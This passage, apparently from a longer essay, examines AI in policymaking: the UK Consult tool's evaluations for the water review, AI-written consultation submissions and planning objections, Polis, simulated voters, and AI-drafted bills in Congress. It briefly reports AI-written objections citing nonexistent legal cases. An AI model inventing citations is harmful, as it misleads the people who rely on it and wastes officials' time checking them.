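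A purpose-built tool has advantages over pasting consultation responses into a chatbot. LOTI's *Consultation thematic analysis using large language models*, an account of tests for London councils, reports that chatbots assigned themes inconsistently and left some responses out.

### The water review

Consult's best-known job was sorting the public's responses to the Independent Water Commission, which asked in 2025 how to reform the regulation of water companies in England and Wales. According to the UK government's press release *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, the tool sorted more than 50,000 responses into themes in about two hours for £240, and experts checked the results in 22 hours. The government credits Consult with helping to speed up the decision to abolish Ofwat, the water regulator.

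In 22 hours, the experts had 1.6 seconds per response, so they cannot have checked them all. Reviewers in Scotland typically took 23 seconds to check one answer. At that speed, the experts could have checked about 3,400 answers in 22 hours, and the water questionnaire had 73 questions. In May 2025 the UK government had promised that officials would always review the themes and how Consult sorted responses into them. For a consultation of this size, officials can only review the sorting of a sample of responses.

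The Independent Water Commission (2025) counted 50,114 responses, of which 48,345, or 96%, came through four campaigns run by pressure groups. The other 1,769 came directly from people and organisations. Two of the campaigns, which produced 4,146 responses, did not follow the questionnaire, so the Commission dealt with those responses separately. Its policy experts also individually read the long submissions from water companies, regulators and environmental groups, the sources with the most detailed knowledge. The AI themes therefore mostly summarised what members of the public had written.

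One result shows how much had already been decided when the questions were written. The Commission asked people to choose their most important outcome from a list that included cleaner water, lower bills and less flooding. "Other" came second, with 17%. When people explained what they meant, the most common theme was nationalisation, which appeared in 19% of the explanations. The sorting worked well here because it found an answer missing from the list. But the government had ruled out nationalisation before the review began, so a more accurate theme count would not have put it on the agenda.

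### Agreement with human analysts

The evaluations of Consult mainly use the F1 score, which combines two measures. Recall is the share of the correct themes that the tool found, and precision is the share of the tool's themes that were correct. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If a human reviewer assigns the themes rent and mould to a response, and Consult assigns only rent, precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67. The evaluators score every response this way, treating the reviewer's themes as correct, and average the scores.

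Makinson and colleagues tested Consult on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) covers a larger Department for Work and Pensions consultation on disability benefits, in which 125 people reviewed 87,738 answers. The scores for the water review come from the government's press release.

| Consultation | Consult against reviewers | Reviewers against each other |
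|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic procedures, Scotland | 0.76 | 0.81, from an earlier consultation |
| Water review | 0.79 and 0.82, for two groups | 0.74 |
| Disability benefits | 0.816 | 0.710 |

The way the benefits test worked would make Consult appear to do better than people in the last two rows even if it were no better. Reviewers saw the themes that Consult had ticked and corrected them, leaving 73% of its answers unchanged. If two reviewers each do that, and make their changes independently, both will leave the same answer alone only 53% of the time. They will tend to agree with each other less than either agrees with Consult, because both are editing the same draft. A tired reviewer who accepts a doubtful tick also raises Consult's score.

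The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) suggests how much a tool's score can depend on whether reviewers see its output first. The department's tool, which is based on Google's Gemini models, had an F1 score of 0.75 when people had assigned the themes without seeing its output, and 0.93 when they corrected its output. The two tests used different consultations, so the method may not explain the whole gap. The 0.75 is probably the more relevant figure for a sceptic, and it is a respectable score for a task on which trained people often disagree.

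In the press release's more flattering comparison for the water review, Consult agreed with at least one of two expert groups 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. But Consult had two chances to agree, and each group had one. If agreement means choosing identical themes, a third human group that matched each of the others 55% of the time could score as much as 77% by the measure used for Consult. So Consult may have a real advantage, but it is much smaller than 28 percentage points.

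The benefits evaluation produced an odd result for responses from an outside campaign. In the first round, Consult scored about 0.46 and 0.42 against the two sets of reviewers, who scored only 0.48 against each other. In a second round with one reviewer per response, Consult's score rose to 0.86. The Incubator for AI found this encouraging, but a score that roughly doubles between rounds reflects the reviewers at least as much as the tool.

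Makinson and colleagues argue that the ranking of themes matters more than exact scores, because ministers mostly want to know what came top. Across the six Scottish questions, reviewers' corrections to Consult's work moved themes by about one place or less on average. But in the report's own example, the second question, the corrections changed which theme came first. Consult had put theme A ahead of theme B by 318 responses to 277, and after the corrections B led by 329 to 250.

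All of these scores measure whether Consult puts responses under the right headings. They don't measure whether the headings themselves are right, which matters more for framing. The only test of theme generation mentioned in DSIT's record used synthetic data, in which the developers invented respondents with known views. The Department for Transport ran a blind test of its own tool on real responses. The tool found 124 of the 165 themes that human analysts had found, or 75%, with a range of 57% to 85% on individual questions. Half of the themes it produced matched none of the human ones. Some of those may be inventions and others points that the analysts missed, but the test did not separate the two.

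The benefits evaluation also found that Consult sorted the answers of disabled and non-disabled people about equally well. It did not test for differences by age, ethnicity or fluency in English. The teams that built both tools also ran the evaluations.

### A problem that fifty people raise

Suppose an analyst has 50,000 responses and builds the theme list from a random 2,000, or 4% of them. Fifty people have written about the same problem, for instance landlords who raise the rent after a complaint about mould. On average the sample will contain two of their letters. The chance that it contains none is about

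0.96⁵⁰ ≈ 0.13,

so 13% of the time the analyst will never see the problem. If it takes three letters before she counts something as a theme, it will fail to make the list about 68% of the time.

Human analysts who sample run the same risk, and their samples are often smaller. In its guidance, the Department for Transport recommends building the list from 100 to 200 responses. A sample of 200 out of 50,000 responses has an 82% chance of missing all fifty letters.

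Consult generates themes from all the available responses rather than a sample, which removes this source of error. For the benefits consultation, however, officials had to generate the themes before the deadline, so late responses did not influence the list. A reviewer later checked 200 responses to each question and found that Consult still sorted them well. But a problem mentioned in one late response in a thousand would have had only an 18% chance of appearing in those 200.

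A problem can also disappear after the model has read every letter about it. Fifty letters among 50,000 are spread thinly over many batches, and any theme they produce can be lost when themes are merged. The Scottish test suggests that this happens. Reviewers marked 14% of responses as containing something that was not on the list of themes (793 times, against 47 for Consult). Some of those marks were mistakes, or a way to record a negative tone. But when the reviewers went back to the longer list from before the final merging, they felt it had covered most of the missing points. They concluded that they should have changed the original themes less.

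In the later benefits consultation, officials worked from the long list, and reviewers found unlisted points in only 4.5% of responses. The Incubator for AI takes this as evidence that the list missed no common theme, which seems fair. But the figure is weak evidence about uncommon themes, since 4.5% is still about 3,200 responses. The test of rankings left out every theme that fewer than 5% of responses mentioned, so it would not have covered a point made in 50 of 50,000 letters, or 0.1%.

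As part of a wider argument about AI and democracy, the philosopher Seth Lazar has objected that language models used this way drop rare but important points when they summarise. A method that ranks themes by frequency will put a point made by only one person last, however important it is. If one housing lawyer notices that a draft rent cap exempts any flat that the landlord has repainted, the minister needs to know, even if 49,999 other people missed it.

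Submissions that nobody reads are lost entirely. Hiring consultants to analyse one consultation can cost up to £100,000 and take months, according to the Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, so a department that cannot afford this may read only a sample or consult less often. People assigned to read every response also make mistakes. In an early test that DSIT describes, human labellers made procedural errors on 29 of 1,200 responses, including skipping some.

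The reply is convincing where the alternative is a sample of 200. It is weaker where the department would otherwise have paid someone to read every letter, because a housing official might have noticed the lawyer's letter. The Department for Transport has tried to address the objection by having its tool produce a second list of "golden insights", points that only a few people made but that may matter for policy. Reviewers kept about nine in ten of them, but they were judging the tool's own suggestions, so this does not show how many such points it missed. Nobody has published the most useful test, which would be to hide a few dozen important letters in a large consultation and count how many reach the final report.

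Outsiders could also look for missing points if they had the submissions. In answer to a parliamentary question about publishing the water submissions, the environment minister Emma Hardy (2025), in *Independent Water Commission*, said that the decision was the Commission's, not the government's. Until somebody publishes them, a campaigner who suspects that the themes left something out cannot prove it.

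Consult is still being trialled. In September 2026, the Incubator for AI was not accepting new consultations and planned a wider release for 2027.

### When AI writes the submissions

People can also use language models to write comments to the government. In 2019 Max Weiss, then a student at Harvard, used a model far weaker than today's to write 1,001 comments, which he sent to a federal consultation on Idaho's Medicaid programme. They made up more than half of all the comments, and he then withdrew them. People who tried to tell his comments from human ones did no better than chance.

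In Britain, companies now sell AI-written objections to people who oppose building projects. The Guardian reported in 2025 on Objector, which a couple in Kent created after a long planning dispute. It scans a planning application, ranks the possible grounds for objection by strength, and writes the letter. Its founders present it as help for residents who cannot pay a planning consultant, and it helps them in the same way that low-cost drafting could help a tenants' union. A planning lawyer told the paper that his firm had seen AI-written objections citing nonexistent cases, each of which a council officer has to check.

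Such a tool can change the stated problem as well as the wording. A resident may dislike a block of flats because of the noise, but send a letter about road safety because the software identifies that as the strongest legal ground. If 200 neighbours do the same, the council will conclude that the neighbourhood is worried about traffic. Planning consultants have always given this kind of advice, but few residents could afford it.

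A higher volume of responses also makes counting them less informative. Suppose 2,000 households live near a site. If writing an objection takes an evening, the 100 households that care most write one, but if it takes five minutes, 400 do. The council receives four times as many objections although nobody's opinion has changed, and it cannot compare the number with last year's. Under English planning law, councils must weigh the planning grounds, so the number of letters is not supposed to decide the matter. The problem is greater for national consultations, because their reports count how often each theme came up. The Department for Transport tells its analysts to write "a dominant view was" instead of giving a percentage, because respondents are not a representative sample of the public.

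Officials have long dealt with mass campaigns by recognising the template. In the water review, 970 people sent the same text from the charity WildFish, and the Commission treated it as a single campaign. If each of them had asked a model to reword the text, the letters might have passed for individual replies. They would then have made up 35% of the responses outside the other three campaigns. Consult would have sorted each one correctly, and the report would have shown widespread and apparently spontaneous concern. This wouldn't be fraud, because the 970 supporters would be real people who held that opinion, but the minister could easily mistake one organisation's text for 970 separate opinions.

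### When participants write the statements

The number of people who think to mention a point in a consultation is a poor measure of how many would agree with it. Polis, an open-source discussion platform, measures agreement directly. An organiser sets a topic, and participants write short statements about it. Everyone else sees the statements one at a time and votes to agree, disagree or pass. Participants cannot reply to one another. The software then groups people who vote similarly and shows which statements divide the groups and which all of them support.

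The difference could be large for the fifty tenants with mould. Suppose 1,000 people take part in a consultation on rents and 30 of them mention, unprompted, that landlords punish complaints. If themes are ranked by how many people mention them, this one scores 3% and ends up near the bottom of the report. On Polis, one tenant can submit it as a statement for others to vote on, and the number of people who thought of it barely affects its score. If 400 people see the statement and 300 agree, it scores 75% and may well come top.

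The best-known use of Polis is vTaiwan, a process that volunteers from Taiwan's civic technology movement set up with the government. In 2015, participants used it to discuss how to regulate Uber. They split into two groups, one favouring the company and the other siding with taxi drivers. As they kept adding statements and trying to win votes from the other side, nearly everyone came to support some proposals, including one for the government to use the occasion to improve ordinary taxis. The discussion was now partly about what was wrong with taxis, a subject that an official's questionnaire would have covered only if the official had already thought of it.

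| | Consult | Polis |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the topic | The department | The organiser |
| Who words the problems | A model, then officials | Participants |
| What the numbers measure | How many people mentioned a point | How many agreed when they saw it |
| Where a rare point can get lost | Merging of themes | Too few people see the statement |
| Long, technical evidence | Can sort it, but loses detail | Does not fit in a short statement |

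Polis lets the public word the problems, but organisers choose the topic, usually write a few statements to start the discussion, and can remove others. Participants are volunteers, as in any consultation, and someone with many accounts can cast many votes. Polis also would not have suited the water companies' submissions, which were much longer than a sentence or two.

Polis also leaves open what government does with the result. Taiwanese ministries chose when to take part in vTaiwan, and its conclusions did not bind them. Most of its topics came from the digital economy, where the parties had few fixed positions to defend. A government that had ruled out nationalising water could run the discussion on Polis, see a statement in favour of nationalisation win by a wide margin, and still leave it off the agenda. But the statement would be public in the participant's own words, along with the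 votes for it, and an opposition party could quote both.

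## Can simulated voters show politicians what the electorate cares about?

Consultations and Polis discussions only collect the views of people who take part, and pollsters have trouble finding participants too. Response rates to American telephone surveys fell from more than 35% in the 1990s to 6% in 2018, according to *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026). Researchers can simulate respondents without any participants by telling a language model to reply as people with given characteristics, a method called silicon sampling.

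Most tests of the method check whether it can estimate support for a known policy or candidate. A party choosing its priorities has the harder task of learning which problems people want solved, including any that nobody at its headquarters has heard of.

### From a profile to a percentage

Neruda, Bakoš and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models*, simulated the 2021 Czech parliamentary election in four steps:

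1. They built a profile of each of the 3,880 people in a representative survey, using ten characteristics such as age, education, region, income and interest in politics.
2. They wrote each profile as a first-person description in Czech and had a model complete it. One described a 43-year-old man with a full-time job in a small place in the Beroun district, and ended: "In the 2021 parliamentary elections, I voted for:".
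3. They repeated this for everyone, each time in a new session, so that earlier answers could not affect later ones.
4. The model gave the probability that each person had voted, and the probability of each party if they had. The researchers multiplied the two and added up the results.

Suppose the model gives a pensioner a 90% chance of voting, and a 60% chance of choosing party A if she does. It gives a young tenant 50% and 20%. Party A then receives 0.54 expected votes from the pensioner and 0.10 from the tenant, or 46% of the 1.4 expected votes. If both people counted equally, it would get 40%.

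Weighting by turnout makes sense for predicting an election, but not for listing the public's problems. The smallest model in the Czech study gave 61% of the respondents a zero chance of voting. If a party used the same weights to find out which problems people want solved, it would ignore those respondents' answers.

### Companies and campaigns

Several companies sell simulated respondents. *AI polls are fake polls*, an article on the polling analyst Nate Silver's website, describes presentations by two of them, Aaru and Electric Twin, at a conference in Oxford soon after the 2024 US election. Before the election, headlines about Aaru had claimed that chatbots predict elections better than humans. None of the tests below examined Aaru's own system, so they do not show whether that claim is true.

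The polling company Ipsos tested AI personas during a British general election campaign. Ipsos' *Marginal Moments* reports that after reading statements by local candidates, four in five personas preferred a candidate from a party they had not preferred before. Summaries of debate news had little effect on their preferences. Real voters are unlikely to change their preferences so easily after reading candidates' statements. Ipsos warns that personas can't reproduce the complexity of human decisions, and recommends them mainly for early creative work.

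Campaigns seldom publish their private research, so it is hard to tell how many parties use such tools. In *Fake Plastic Voters*, Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues (2026) describe the use of simulation for focus groups (small moderated discussions) as still emerging. They expect that campaigns under pressure will tend to choose simulation because it takes hours, while a round of human focus groups takes weeks.

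### Predicting a result or remembering it

The best Czech simulations missed the parties' vote shares by about 2.5 percentage points on average, roughly as much as pollsters had before the election. But when Neruda and colleagues asked one of the models, GPT-4.1, for the result directly, it was off by only 0.5 points, evidently because the result was in its training data. The simulations therefore provide little evidence of how the method would do in a future election. Neruda and colleagues use them to find out what models have learned about Czech society and don't offer them as a forecasting tool.

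Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* avoided this problem by finalizing its forecasts for 14 US Senate races five weeks before the vote. The researchers created 1,000 voter profiles per state and had OpenAI's GPT-6-sol estimate how each would vote. They later compared preliminary results with the forecasts and with polling averages from the day the forecasts were finalized.

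| | Simulated voters | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the margin between the two parties (root mean square) | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards the Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Error that remains without the lean | about 6.0 points | about 5.1 points |
| Winners called correctly, out of 14 | 9 | 10 |

The third row is calculated from the first two, since the square of the total error equals the square of the average lean plus the square of the remaining error. For the simulation, that gives √(8.3² − 5.7²) ≈ 6.0. Both methods leaned the same way, but the polls leaned less, which accounts for about two-thirds of the difference between the squared errors. The rest is because the polls were also more accurate on individual races. A difference of one correctly called winner out of 14 is too small to show which method is better at picking winners.

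Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it had a commercial interest in the simulation performing badly. A competitor could perhaps have built a better simulation. However, Verasight describes its method publicly and used a recent model, and the result doesn't make polls look good either. An average error of this size would predict the wrong winner in many close races.

Parikh and colleagues examined a simpler approach, in which models predict public opinion directly instead of playing individual voters. During the 2024 campaign, other researchers had asked a range of models almost daily to predict what percentage of voters would have a favourable opinion of each candidate. All nine models with usable answers about Kamala Harris overestimated her favourability. The median estimate was about 60%, some 10 to 15 points above the average of five real polls, and GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo gave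 estimates well over 80%. Models with internet access were not consistently more accurate. The errors for Donald Trump were smaller and went in both directions. The comparison is imperfect because the models were predicting an exit poll of voters, while three of the five polls covered all adults, but this difference can hardly explain estimates over 80%.

These two results suggest that a party can't measure a model's partisan lean once and subtract it from later predictions. The 2024 predictions overstated the Democrat's support, whereas Verasight's simulated voters were too Republican in 2026. The models and methods differed, and Verasight had matched its profiles partly to the 2024 result, so they may not have reflected how the electorate had changed since then.

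### The right order and the wrong size

Parties also want to know which of several messages will change more minds. Models seem to be better at predicting this. For *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, published in *Nature*, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) collected 70 American survey experiments with 119,330 participants and 469 measured effects. They had GPT-4 simulate how people would respond to each version of the material, and compared its answers across versions. Its predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. An earlier working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reported a correlation of 0.85 for a slightly different set of effects.

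Memorization doesn't explain this result, because the correlation remained high for experiments that were still unpublished when the model's training ended. The correlation was lower in a second collection of 15 very large studies with 606 effects, but still comparable to that of pooled expert forecasts.

But the simulations systematically overstated the size of the effects, which a high correlation can hide. Suppose three ways of describing high rents raise support for a rent cap by 1, 2 and 4 points, and a simulation predicts 3, 6 and 12. The predictions correlate perfectly with the true effects, so a party that uses them will pick the best description. It will also expect three times the actual benefit, so it may drop its minimum wage bill to campaign on rents. A party can choose between messages on one subject by knowing only their order, but it also needs accurate sizes to choose between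 subjects, unless the model exaggerates every subject equally.

### How an average can hide a conflict

Suppose residents of a city rate a proposed rent cap from 1 (strongly against) to 7 (strongly in favour). Half answer 1 and half answer 7, so the average is 4. If every simulated resident answers 4, the simulation matches the average but doesn't show that residents disagree. The standard deviation, a measure of how far answers typically lie from the average, is 3 for the real residents and 0 for the simulated ones.

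A minister who sees only the simulation will think that nobody cares much about rents, and may leave the issue off the agenda. Or she may propose a weak cap because she thinks everyone can accept it, when no resident holds a moderate view. Schattschneider thought that politics depends on which conflicts win public attention, and the simulation of this city leaves out the conflict that was most likely to win it.

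Neruda and colleagues summarise a 2024 study by Bisbee and colleagues in which simulated answers matched Americans' average answers but varied much less than real ones. When Bisbee's team used the simulated answers to estimate how personal characteristics relate to opinions, nearly half of the estimates differed significantly from those based on real people, and in a third of cases the direction was reversed. An error of that kind could lead a party to believe that older people favour rent caps more than young people do when the opposite is true.

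One reason simulated voters can overstate agreement is that a model may give each voter the most likely answer. If 70% of a group supports a rent cap, support is the most likely answer for any one member, so simulating 100 members this way will show 100% support.

Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) found this pattern in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*. They used 84 questions on political issues from a 2022 survey of about 60,000 Americans and divided the respondents into 20 groups by ideology, gender and race. For each question and group, they had GPT-4o-mini answer twenty times as a single member of the group. The twenty answers were often identical.

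They then asked the model directly what share of the group would choose each answer. These estimates came closer to the group's real average in 73% of the 1,680 comparisons and got the spread roughly right. They still missed the average by about 15% of the length of the scale, with larger errors for conservatives. The survey came out seven months before the model's training data ended, so that data may have included some of the results.

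Asking a model for percentages is the more accurate method, but it least resembles listening to voters. The model forecasts a poll, so there is no simulated tenant to ask why she supports the cap. The forecast can also have a realistic spread of answers and still get the average wrong, as the predictions about Harris showed.

Newer research suggests that language models cause only part of the lost variety. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three models people's answers to 28 survey questions in Taiwan and asked them to predict the same people's answers to 14 others. The best model was right 52% of the time, compared with 47% for always guessing the most common answer. A conventional statistical method trained on other people in the survey reached 58%. Its predictions also varied less than the real answers, with 72% of their spread, compared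 with 67% to 85% for the language models. The language models were also told how the population as a whole had answered, which a party would not know for a new question.

The language models did worst on whether Taiwan should move towards independence or unification with China, the country's central political dispute. They matched people's positions 23% of the time, compared with 56% for the statistical method. The question's eleven-point scale makes exact matches harder, but both methods used it. Ku and colleagues suspect that safety training makes models give noncommittal answers on such a sensitive subject. If so, simulated voters may be least reliable on the disagreements that matter most in a country's politics.

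*Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (2026) reports that labelling the ends of the left–right scale in the instructions made the divisions between simulated political camps more realistic, but did not restore the variety among individuals. Verasight's Senate forecasts, which used a much newer model than Bisbee's team did, also got the direction of most differences between groups right but underestimated their size.

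### A grievance the model has not read about

All these studies started from questions or messages that people had already written. A new grievance has to get in some other way.

Suppose a large landlord starts charging tenants 15 euros a month to pay their rent through an app. The fee affects 2% of the city's adults and makes them angry, but nobody has written about it yet. If a pollster asks 100 randomly chosen residents what is bothering them, the chance that at least one is paying the fee is

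1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87.

A real resident may well mention the fee. A party that asks 10,000 simulated residents the same question will not hear about it, because the fee appears neither in their profiles nor in the text the model learned from. Simulating a million residents would not help. The usual margin of error, about 3 percentage points for a sample of 1,000, measures the chance variation that comes from sampling real people, but with simulated people it shows only how consistently the model answers.

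The party could give the model recent news and letters from constituents. If the letters mention the fee, the model can too, but then the letters revealed the grievance, and the model's task is similar to sorting consultation responses. If a newspaper has covered the fee, a journalist has already identified the problem. The school administrators of Springdale kept their complaints to themselves, so there would be no text about those complaints to give the model.

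The limited evidence on new questions is discouraging. Verasight's first experiment, recapped in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, used profiles of 1,500 real respondents to simulate answers to questions about Trump's approval, voting for Congress and, as a new topic, housing zoning. The estimate of Trump's approval was off by about four points, which looked tolerable. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II* concludes that the method can approximate answers to the most common poll questions but fails on most new ones. Using GPT-5 and adding more information about each person did not reliably help, and in one case the error on attitudes to immigration was 11.3 points.

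The models also almost never answered "don't know", although about 3% of people did, according to an extract from the first report, posted on the statistics blog FlowingData. This hardly affects the result on a familiar subject, but when an issue has just come up, most people may not have a view yet, and the simulation will still report one for them.

Simulation errors are largest for the voters parties already know least about. In the Senate races, the simulation was least accurate for young voters, independents and people who had not voted in 2024. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) warns that when researchers have little data on a population, simulated opinions can look plausible but differ greatly from those of real subgroups. It advises against using simulations as a substitute for talking to people, especially those in hard-to-reach groups.

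A model can still be useful for finding neglected problems, as long as nobody relies on its percentages. It was trained on far more complaints from tenants than any minister has read. A member of parliament with no research budget could ask it for twenty problems that young tenants might have and take the list to a tenants' meeting. The tenants can cross out the wrong items, even if they are half the list, and add what is missing.

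Researchers could easily run a better test of whether simulations can identify voters' problems. They could ask a few thousand people an open question about local problems, put the same question to a simulation before publishing people's answers, and count how many of the problems people named also appeared in the simulation's answers. The result would be more useful to a party setting its agenda than another comparison of vote shares.

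### Proposals that real voters never see

A party can save money by testing proposals on simulated voters first and polling real voters only on those that do well. But if simulated voters reject a proposal that real voters would have supported, the poll won't reveal the mistake, because the proposal was never in it.

Suppose a party has 100 proposals, of which real voters would support 40, and its simulation classifies 80% of both the popular and the unpopular ones correctly. The simulation approves 32 popular proposals and 12 unpopular ones. The party polls voters on these 44 and discovers the 12 mistakes. The simulation has also rejected 8 proposals that voters would have supported, but the party doesn't poll voters on rejected proposals, so it never learns about those mistakes and its records show only the wrong approvals.

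Those eight are false negatives in Pettit's sense, and he relies on competition between parties to correct such mistakes. But a rival party that uses the same model and profiles will probably drop the same proposals, so competition will not help much in that case.

The party could correct for this by also polling a random sample of the rejected proposals. If it polled a quarter of the 56 rejects, it would find two of the eight popular ones on average. It could then reconsider those two and roughly estimate how often its filter rejects popular proposals.

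Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies political campaigns at Syracuse University, fears a wider version of the same loop. She told Karpas (2026), in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, that political leaders help to set the public agenda, and that if they learn what the public thinks from AI and reflect it back, they build something artificial into shared reality. Suppose a simulation shows crime as voters' biggest concern. Politicians might then talk about crime for six months, and newspapers would report it. Real voters would begin to mention crime to pollsters, and the next model would be trained on the coverage.

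This is a hypothesis, and parts of what it describes are not new. Politicians have long influenced what voters worry about and then cited polls as proof of those worries. But people who answer a real poll can at least say that they are tired of hearing about crime and want better bus service.

### When a party can use them

Novelli and colleagues propose rules for parties that want to simulate focus groups. The most important consideration is the group's purpose, followed by the damage a wrong answer could do and how closely the simulation is based on data about real people.

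| What the party wants to do | Minimum that the rules require |
|---|---|
| Try out messages internally | Invented voters, with or without data behind them |
| Make limited decisions that it can reverse, such as where to send staff | A simulation based on real data, preferably with a quick check by real people |
| Choose paid advertising or target voters | A simulation checked by real people, then human groups or experiments before the final decision |
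| Find out how people make sense of an issue | A focus group of people, led by a person, however low the stakes |

The last row covers most of what a party needs for setting its agenda. Novelli and colleagues call simulations poor substitutes for groups meant to discover what matters to participants. In real groups, people pick up each other's words, change their minds and bring up things the moderator had not planned to discuss. Simulated participants tend to agree with each other, slip out of their roles and lose minority views. In an experiment that Novelli and colleagues describe, simulated participants also kept repeating opinions and soon ran out of new ideas. Novelli told Karpas that models are bad at simulating outliers, the unusual people who often shift others' opinions.

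Testing messages and setting the agenda are less distinct than the table suggests. A party may test "cap the rents" against "raise the wages" as slogans in an internal exercise that the rules treat as low-risk. If the rent slogan loses, the party will probably stop talking about rents and soon stop working on them. The rules would be safer if they treated dropping a subject as a high-stakes decision.

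Human focus groups also have many faults. They typically have six to ten members, who are not a random sample. Retired people, students and people who take part for the money are more likely to turn up. One or two confident speakers can dominate, and others keep unpopular opinions to themselves. Running the same simulated discussion with different participants can at least show how much the result depends on who takes part.

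Parties can misuse findings from both real and simulated focus groups. Novelli and colleagues cite the British Labour Party, where factions selectively leaked focus-group results to win internal arguments. Simulation makes it much easier for parties to repeat a study until it gives the result they want. If each run independently has a 20% chance of favouring the leader's preferred bill, five runs have a 67% chance of producing at least one that does. Five rounds of human groups would take months, and too many people would know about the other four for the party to hide them. A party could limit this misuse by recording every run and showing the full set to everyone who has a say in the decision.

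Over several campaigns, staff who rely on simulations may also get worse at interpreting real conversations, for instance at telling polite agreement from enthusiasm. Novelli and colleagues concede that this danger varies between parties. A small party that has never had the money for focus groups has no such skill to lose, and may gain from having any evidence.

### Evidence or procedure

Even if a prediction is accurate, there is still the question of how a government may use it. The government can treat it as evidence, alongside surveys, letters and officials' advice. Opponents can then dispute it, and a real poll can show that it is wrong. Or the government can use the prediction as a procedure that replaces asking people.

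Suppose a housing ministry holds public consultations only on proposals with at least 40% support among simulated voters. A better model would make fewer mistakes under this rule, but even with a perfect model, the public would lose the chance to respond to the proposals that were screened out. In a consultation, tenants can say that the question is badly put, add a fact the ministry did not know, or change their minds after hearing from landlords. They also know that the ministry has asked them and can complain if it ignores their answers, whereas people whose answers a model has predicted may not know that the subject came up.

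The rule can be unwritten. An adviser who always discards proposals with low simulated support has turned evidence into a procedure, perhaps without noticing. The procedure becomes visible when the public contradicts the prediction. Suppose a rent cap has 12% support in the simulation, and then 4,000 tenants sign a petition for one. The simulation was only evidence if the petition gets the cap onto the ministry's agenda, but it has become the procedure if officials reply to the tenants by quoting the 12%.

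## Do opposition and slow procedure still catch errors when drafts are cheap?

After a proposal survives consultation and polling, someone still has to write it as legal text and check that text. In the US House of Representatives, nonpartisan lawyers in the Office of the Legislative Counsel do much of this work. An aide may bring them a page of notes or a full draft from a lobby group. The lawyers ask what the member wants to achieve, find the existing laws the bill would change, and write or repair the wording. Members may also introduce bills without the lawyers' help.

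In *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel*, Burke (2025), who heads the Office, told the subcommittee that funds it that his staff had prepared 30,494 bills in the previous two-year Congress, nearly three times as many as members introduced, and 21,484 amendments. That is about 380 texts a year for each of the Office's 68 lawyers, or more than one for every day of the year. *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Office had 78 lawyers by Burke's next testimony, in March 2026. But 58% of them had less than ten years' service, up from 40% in 2018.

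### Slower to repair than to write

In August 2026, Owen Dahlkamp of Politico reported that congressional staff and outside groups were using Claude and ChatGPT to write bills, and that the Office's lawyers could take longer to repair such a draft than to write one from scratch. He had interviewed eight current and former officials who have worked with the Office. UNN's *The U.S. Congress is struggling to deal with AI-generated errors* summarises them as saying that AI drafts force the lawyers to spend much more time on review. The claim that repairing a draft can take longer than writing a new one comes from one anonymous person who has advised the Office on the technology, and nobody has published timings. Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol* attributes this claim to Politico's "sources", which makes it sound better supported than it is.

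The claim is still plausible. A lawyer who writes a clause knows what each word is for. When she checks someone else's clause, she has to work that out and then ask whether the sponsor wanted what it does. According to The Insider, Burke warned in March 2026 that text from outside the Office takes much longer to check, whether a person or a computer wrote it. Lobbyists' drafts have always caused this problem, and language models let every congressional office and campaign group produce more outside drafts.

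Babel's *Politico* highlights another complaint from the same interviews, that people who bring in AI drafts often can't explain clearly what result they want. The lawyers can still make such a draft consistent with the rest of the law, but they can't check whether it does what its sponsor intended.

### A rise of 72% in sixty days

Several accounts of the Politico story mention a 72% rise in requests to the Office. Gizmodo's *‘It’s Absolutely Terrifying’* and Realtid's *Skrämmande* both describe the figure as a comparison of 2025 with 2023. Burke's 2025 statement gives a much shorter period for the rise. The Office received 5,623 requests in the first 60 days of the Congress that began in January 2025, up from 3,271 in the first 60 days of the previous one.

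AI may explain part of the rise, but other causes contributed. Members had been introducing more bills for years, from 6,536 in the 2015–16 Congress to 9,709 in the 2021–22 Congress, and ChatGPT came out only in the last weeks of that period. In early 2025 a new president had just taken office and his party controlled both chambers. The Supreme Court had ruled in 2024 that judges should no longer defer to agencies' readings of unclear laws, which gives Congress a reason to write more detailed ones. The House bought its 6,000 Copilot licences after the 60 days ended, although staff could already use public chatbots.

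Whatever caused it, the rise in requests left lawyers less time for each one. Burke expected to have about 25% more lawyers than at the start of 2023, but if requests had stayed 72% higher, each would have received about 73% (1.25/1.72) of the lawyer's time it used to get.

A slow procedure catches errors only if bills have to go through it. The Insider reports that delays at the Office may lead members to introduce AI-written bills directly. The Office itself has created a "formatting only" service for clients who don't want legal review. This frees lawyers for the clients who do, but a bill that no lawyer has checked can then look like any other.

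According to The Insider and Babel, neither chamber is known to have voted on a bill that AI wrote entirely. This is only mildly reassuring, since nobody systematically checks. But most bills never reach a vote, so their mistakes never become law.

Errors are more likely to slip through in large annual bills. When the House considered the defence bill for 2025, members filed more than 1,387 amendments and the House accepted 338, so the text grew from 1,008 pages to 1,484. A doubtful clause in one of those amendments can pass with very little attention. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026) describes an amendment that Representative Anna Paulina Luna's office filed to the defence bill in the summer of 2026. Its summary began with garbled text that included the words "Claude responded:", and a screenshot spread on social media. House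 rules allowed the use of AI. Readers noticed the leftover label, and few would have looked at the summary if an aide had deleted it.

### The wrong category and the missing places

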